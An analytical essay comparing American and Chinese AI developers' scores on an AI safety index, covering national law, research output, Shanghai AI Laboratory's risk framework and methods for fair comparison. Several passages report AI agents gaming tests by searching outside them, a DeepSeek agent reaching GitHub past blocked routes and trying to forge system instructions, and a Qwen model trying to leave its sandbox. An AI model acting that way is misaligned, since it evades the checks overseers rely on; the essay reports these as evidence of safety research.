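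## Comparing developers in different countries

American developers score much higher than Chinese ones in the AI Safety Index. In the Summer 2026 edition, the five US-owned companies average 1.78, on a scale where 2.0 is a C, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The only European company in the index, France's Mistral, scores 0.33.

Among the American companies, scores range from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic. That difference of 2.01 is nearly twice the 1.04 gap between the American and Chinese averages. xAI also scores below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Chinese scores are closer together, from 0.47 to 0.88. Nationality is therefore a poor substitute for assessing each company individually.

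Much of the American lead on the Index comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the American average falls to 1.33 and the gap shrinks by a little under half, to 0.59. In *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic sponsored, host Nathan Labenz argues that most of the reported difference in the safeguards on the models themselves disappears without those two companies. He relies on Concordia AI's scores for 47 models and on Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, who finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to jailbreak, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still.

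Eight companies is also a very small sample. Of the 56 ways to pick three of these eight American and Chinese companies, three (about 5%) give an average no higher than the Chinese average of 0.74, so chance is not a very good explanation for the gap between them. But the eight are not a random sample of either country's developers. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, kept DeepSeek although it had dropped out of the top ten, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent are missing. Adding Moonshot with a hypothetical score of 2.0 would raise the Chinese average to about 1.06.

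We can learn even less about Europe from one company. Google DeepMind counts as American because Google owns it, but its headquarters are in London. If it counted as European, Europe's average would rise from 0.33 to 1.17.

The letter grades for each domain, converted to numbers as before, show where the national gap comes from.

| Domain | Five US-owned companies | Three Chinese companies | Gap |
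|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap is widest in Risk Assessment, where a company earns credit for reported tests that it or its chosen testers ran. It almost disappears in Current Harms, which depends much more on outsiders' benchmarks. Two explanations fit the table. Chinese companies may be doing safety work that they don't publish. They may also be doing well on ordinary harms but doing little about severe risks because the law only requires them to address ordinary harms.

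### What the law already requires

What counts as voluntary safety work depends on the law, which differs between countries.

In China, a company can't launch a generative-AI service for the public until it passes a filing process that includes content tests. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, keeps a register of approved services. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a provincial review comes before the national one, and companies deal with the regulator every week and sometimes every day. For about six months in 2023, the government kept finished chatbots off the market while it wrote its standards. Companies therefore fine-tune their models to avoid forbidden output partly because they need approval to launch.

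The Future of Life Institute noted in its winter 2025 edition that China also has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. It thought these rules gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2026 warns about loss of control, but according to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. A Chinese company that tests its model for help with biological weapons is therefore doing more than the law requires, so that test deserves more credit than a content-safety test from the same company.

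The rules also apply mainly to the service a company offers rather than the underlying model, so a company can meet many of them with a filter on its website. If it also trains refusals into weights that anyone can download, it may be going beyond compliance, although training could just be the cheapest way to pass the tests.

American and European laws now require some safety practices that used to be voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in a public report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes related duties from January 2027. The Future of Life Institute also gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of an Illinois bill, SB 315.

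The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out a way to meet these duties. Signing it makes compliance easier, so it is weak evidence of a company's commitment.

EU law applies to models that companies offer in the EU, wherever their headquarters are, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell in Europe, face the same Act as Mistral. The Act therefore gives little reason to expect European companies to score best, though the Institute calls it a "dissonance" that Europe leads on regulation while Mistral comes last.

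The effect on the evidence can be large. This table uses invented figures for one indicator, a published safety framework.

| Situation | Committed developers that publish | Uncommitted developers that publish | Likelihood ratio if published | Likelihood ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, before the law | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 0.29 |
| United States, with the law in force | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.20 |
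| China, if companies leave such rules to the government | 20% | 8% | 2.5 | 0.87 |

An assessor who starts with a 25% probability that a company is committed to frontier safety would raise it to 47% if the company is American and published a framework before the law required one, but to only 26% if it published afterwards. For a Chinese company, publishing a framework would raise the probability to 45%, and not having one would lower it only to 22%. The probability would fall to 6% for an American company that did not publish one despite being legally required to.

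A Chinese developer without a safety framework still deserves a low grade for that in the Index, but its absence is weaker evidence about motive than it would be elsewhere. This allowance applies less to Z.ai than to DeepSeek or Alibaba, because Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

A lack of public incident reports from a Chinese company doesn't show that its agents are safer or that it is unlawfully hiding anything. Colville explains that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so a company might properly report a break-in by its agents and leave no public trace. The United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring public disclosure either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' break-ins. They deserve some credit for that, though Hugging Face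 told the public about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

### Where Chinese safety research happens

The four Alibaba Cloud papers in the Index's research sheet are a tiny part of China's research on frontier safety.

For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It included only research on large models or on AI for science, so it missed safety work on smaller models. It found an average of 6 papers a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the last six. To identify the leading groups, it looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who probably guided the work, and listed any group with a researcher in that position on at least three papers.

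Most of the eleven groups it found were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Even the corporate groups are hard to assign to a country. ByteDance's group qualified, but the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. Another was at Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company.

Concordia AI released a new edition and a companion website in July 2026. According to The Cognitive Revolution, its database now shows 50 to 60 Chinese papers a month, about four times the rate of early 2024. The podcast's notes put the 2023 rate at "a couple" a month, but Concordia AI's earlier report gave six for most of that year. Output has grown more than twentyfold from the podcast's figure, or about ninefold from Concordia AI's. Labenz guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a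 few hundred papers a month. That range is too wide to support much more than the conclusion that China no longer trails by orders of magnitude.

The subjects of Chinese research have also changed. In 2024 Concordia AI found little work on interpreting frontier models. By 2026 researchers had published on this subject, on models that copy themselves, and on models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

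Universities and state bodies do most of this work partly because of how China funds research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, argues that lack of money is the main obstacle to independent safety work in China. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, mostly for established causes such as health and education, compared with $557 billion in the United States. A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. The writer estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety and finds almost nothing comparable for independent groups in China, so graduates there who worry about severe risks usually have to find a different job.

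These papers are little evidence of what the companies themselves spend, but they show that China has plenty of safety researchers a company could try to hire.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most important of the state-backed bodies. ChinaTalk credits it with roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database. If that share held in mid-2026, the laboratory was producing five or six papers a month, which is more in one month than the Index's sheet lists in total for the three Chinese companies since 2023. The two sources use different criteria, but the difference would have to be very large to explain this gap.

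Safety was not originally the laboratory's stated focus. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese bodies that do similar work to AI safety institutes (AISIs), described the laboratory's main aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs. By then the laboratory had already built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and manipulation. It now has a dedicated safety programme, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group that writes national AI safety standards. He argues that safety should rise as fast as capability, following a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Labenz found that few people in the field in China dispute that the country is below that line.

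In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks, and the two organisations also published results from evaluations based on it. The framework has two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or released further until the risk has been dealt with.

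In that first round, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for automating AI research. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models did not. Most models were above it for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that they were also above it for biological and chemical risks. These results describe the models of mid-2025. The cyber finding in particular is out of date, given what British and American testers later found when they tried Kimi K3 on a simulated network.

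In its February 2026 update, the laboratory added a harder test of self-replication, in which the model has limited resources, and observed how agents behaved when they interacted with each other online. It also tried ways to reduce the risks, which is more useful to a developer than reporting more failures.

The framework is useful for judging companies mainly because it removes one excuse for not publishing their own. From July 2025, any Chinese developer had a domestic example to copy and, because it came from a state-backed institution, some assurance that publishing such a document was acceptable. DeepSeek took about 17 months to publish its policy on releasing weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no published framework when the Index stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

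The laboratory can't easily serve as the kind of outside tester that Western companies invite in before a release. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that the laboratory builds its own models and may also evaluate its competitors'. Alibaba, for example, would have an ordinary business reason not to show it an unreleased model. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal power to demand early access to a model, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

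China also has no close equivalent of the UK AI Security Institute. It presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as its counterpart. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association was a network of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models. A committed Chinese company would therefore find it harder than a committed American one to earn credit on the Index's indicator for external testing before release. It could still hire a private tester or publish its own results.

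### Why Chinese companies score lower

Observers have offered several explanations for the national gap, and some of them would make it much worse evidence about commitment than others.

The least flattering view is that Chinese companies treat safety as compliance. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society spoke to developers and others at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and concluded that this was generally true of the leading laboratories. Graylin and colleagues report that people close to the regulators defined safety in practice as security and control of information. They paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities. AI Safety in China reports that a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely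 in the near term. The Index's reviewers told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek that waiting for government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

This fits the domain grades, in which Chinese companies do about as well as American ones on harms that China's regulator cares about and get nothing for tests of severe risks. However, Graylin's interviews were informal and anonymous, and he doesn't say how many people he spoke to at each company. Triolo attended the same conference and got the impression that Chinese thinking on safety had changed a great deal in a year.

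The companies' technical papers also include findings that no regulator asked for. Colville read the 2026 papers and found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents using their network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's agent reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had blocked other routes, and it tried to forge system instructions. In September Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and reported that its own model also tried to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. These companies had a commercial reason to study reward hacking, but much less reason to publish the results.

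Graylin's contacts at the laboratories preferred to blame a shortage of computing power. Export controls keep the best American chips out of China, and practitioners described Huawei's as about two generations behind. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Huawei's chips. Several people argued that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners on testing, and that the United States would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. This argument suits them because they want the controls lifted, but it is not absurd. A company that has a tenth of a rival's computing power and uses the same share of it for safety will run a tenth as many tests.

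It explains small numbers better than it explains zeros. The Index's sheet lists 46 safety papers from Anthropic between January 2023 and May 2026. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's resources and the same commitment would be expected to publish 4.6. If papers appear roughly at random, the chance that it would publish none is

$$e^{-4.6} \approx 0.01$$

DeepSeek and Z.ai each published none. They either had far less than a tenth of the resources, devoted a smaller share of them to safety research, or kept the work private. The shortage of chips explains a missing safety framework even less well, because writing one takes no computing power.

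Foreigners who rely on English could also miss some of the work, and will underestimate how much attention AI safety gets in China. When Tsinghua University launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, Labenz could find no English coverage of it. He also found that a large Chinese technology company has an agent summarise American discussion of AI safety every day, and he doubts that many American companies do the reverse. But the language barrier does little to explain the Chinese companies' low scores. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and reads the Chinese sources, also places Chinese models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's on safety. Leading Chinese developers also publish many of their technical reports in English, because they want foreigners to use their models.

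A better explanation may be that Western indices reward Western forms of disclosure. Information Sharing, for example, includes indicators for reporting to a G7 process, signing the EU's Code of Practice and answering the Institute's survey. China is not in the G7, and a company with few European customers has little reason to sign the Code. Labenz's best guess about the missing frameworks is that Chinese companies and officials see standard-setting as the government's job, so a company that published its own standards would seem to be overstepping.

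An assessor can test part of this by leaving out Information Sharing. The gap between the American and Chinese average letter grades then barely falls, from 1.13 to 1.09. But most of the other domains also depend on publication, so this shows only that the most obviously Western indicators aren't responsible for the gap.

The choice of what to count can matter more. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 3.6% of Chinese releases, while The Cognitive Revolution says that five out of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, because the first counts releases and the second counts companies, and a company needs only one published result to be among the five. Arab 48 explains that SemiAnalysis presented its figure as a measure of what an outside reader can check, which is narrower than everything the companies do.

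The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for national differences. For each domain, it gave reviewers a short description of the relevant Chinese laws and standards, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of self-regulation. It also included the EU's Code and American state laws as a baseline. Reviewers used their own judgement about how to apply this information in their grading. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

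Chinese companies therefore got credit for their government's work. The Institute says that the ratings of all three largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Giving this credit is fair for measuring how well the public is protected, since a rule that companies obey protects people whatever the companies think of it, but it is the wrong adjustment for judging commitment. The Index may overrate Chinese companies' commitment by counting what they had to do, or underrate it by missing what they did privately, and nobody knows which error is larger.

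Of these explanations, compliance fits the evidence best. A habit of leaving public standards to the state probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Scarce computing power plausibly reduces how much they test, but it doesn't explain why companies that can afford to train a frontier model and advertise its score on a cybersecurity benchmark so rarely say what score would worry them.

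### Making a fair comparison

It helps to compare pairs of companies that are based in different countries but are otherwise similar, most importantly in model capability, company size and whether they release their models' weights.

Alibaba Cloud and Meta can reasonably be compared because both belong to large internet businesses that have released some open-weight models and kept others closed. Meta scores 1.32 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. The difference of 0.45 is less than half the gap between the national averages, and part of it may be because Meta answered the Institute's survey and Alibaba did not. Among the younger companies known for open-weight models, Z.ai scores 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral, the European company, 0.33. Neither comparison matches developers closely on capability. An assessor could compare safeguards better by testing two open-weight models of about the same strength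 in the same way, without filters.

Ownership can matter as much as size. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and says its value depends partly on expected state support. Giving up revenue is good evidence of a company's commitment to safety if the company needs that revenue. If DeepSeek doesn't need it, delaying a product launch would be weaker evidence of commitment there than at OpenAI.

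The next step is to read the sources in their original language, or have someone else do it. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as *The State of AI Safety in China* explains, so an "AI *anquan*" team might work on keeping models under control or on keeping hackers out of the data centre. If the Chinese name of ByteDance's new department for data and safety uses *anquan*, "data security" could be an equally good translation, and the department would then be even weaker evidence of work on severe risks.

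The assessor can then exclude what the law requires by recording when each practice began and when any law began to require it, and giving credit only for what came earlier or goes further. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, predates California's law by more than two years, so it counts in full. A framework first published in 2026 counts only for the promises that the law didn't require. For Chinese companies, content-safety tests don't count because the law requires them, but Alibaba's report on its model's attempts to leave the sandbox does. In February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. These also count, but only as much as any other untested promise.

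Governments also order restrictions that could be mistaken for a developer's own caution. Within days of Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department had it suspended under an export-control directive. Anthropic's customers lost access, but Anthropic did not choose the suspension. China introduced export controls on AI in the autumn. *AI Safety in China* judged in October that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. Still, if DeepSeek withholds the weights of its next model, an assessor should first find out whether it was free to release them.

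Finally, it is worth comparing how companies change, because many of the differences between countries stay roughly constant from one year to the next. If a Chinese company publishes less because of a lasting national habit, the habit lowers its score in both years and cancels out of the change:

$$\text{relative change} = (\text{China}_{\text{later}} - \text{China}_{\text{earlier}}) - (\text{US}_{\text{later}} - \text{US}_{\text{earlier}})$$

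Between the Index's summer editions of 2025 and 2026, DeepSeek and Z.ai gained 0.18 points on average. The five American companies gained an average of 0.03, but that includes xAI's fall of 0.58, some of which probably reflects its failure to answer the survey. The other four gained an average of 0.18, the same as the two Chinese companies. So these scores show no sign that the gap between the countries was closing or widening, at least before the accidents and new policies of the second half of 2026. Comparing gains removes the effect of changes in the panel and the indicators if they affected both groups equally, but not the effect of a new law that applied to only one group. American companies were preparing for several such laws.
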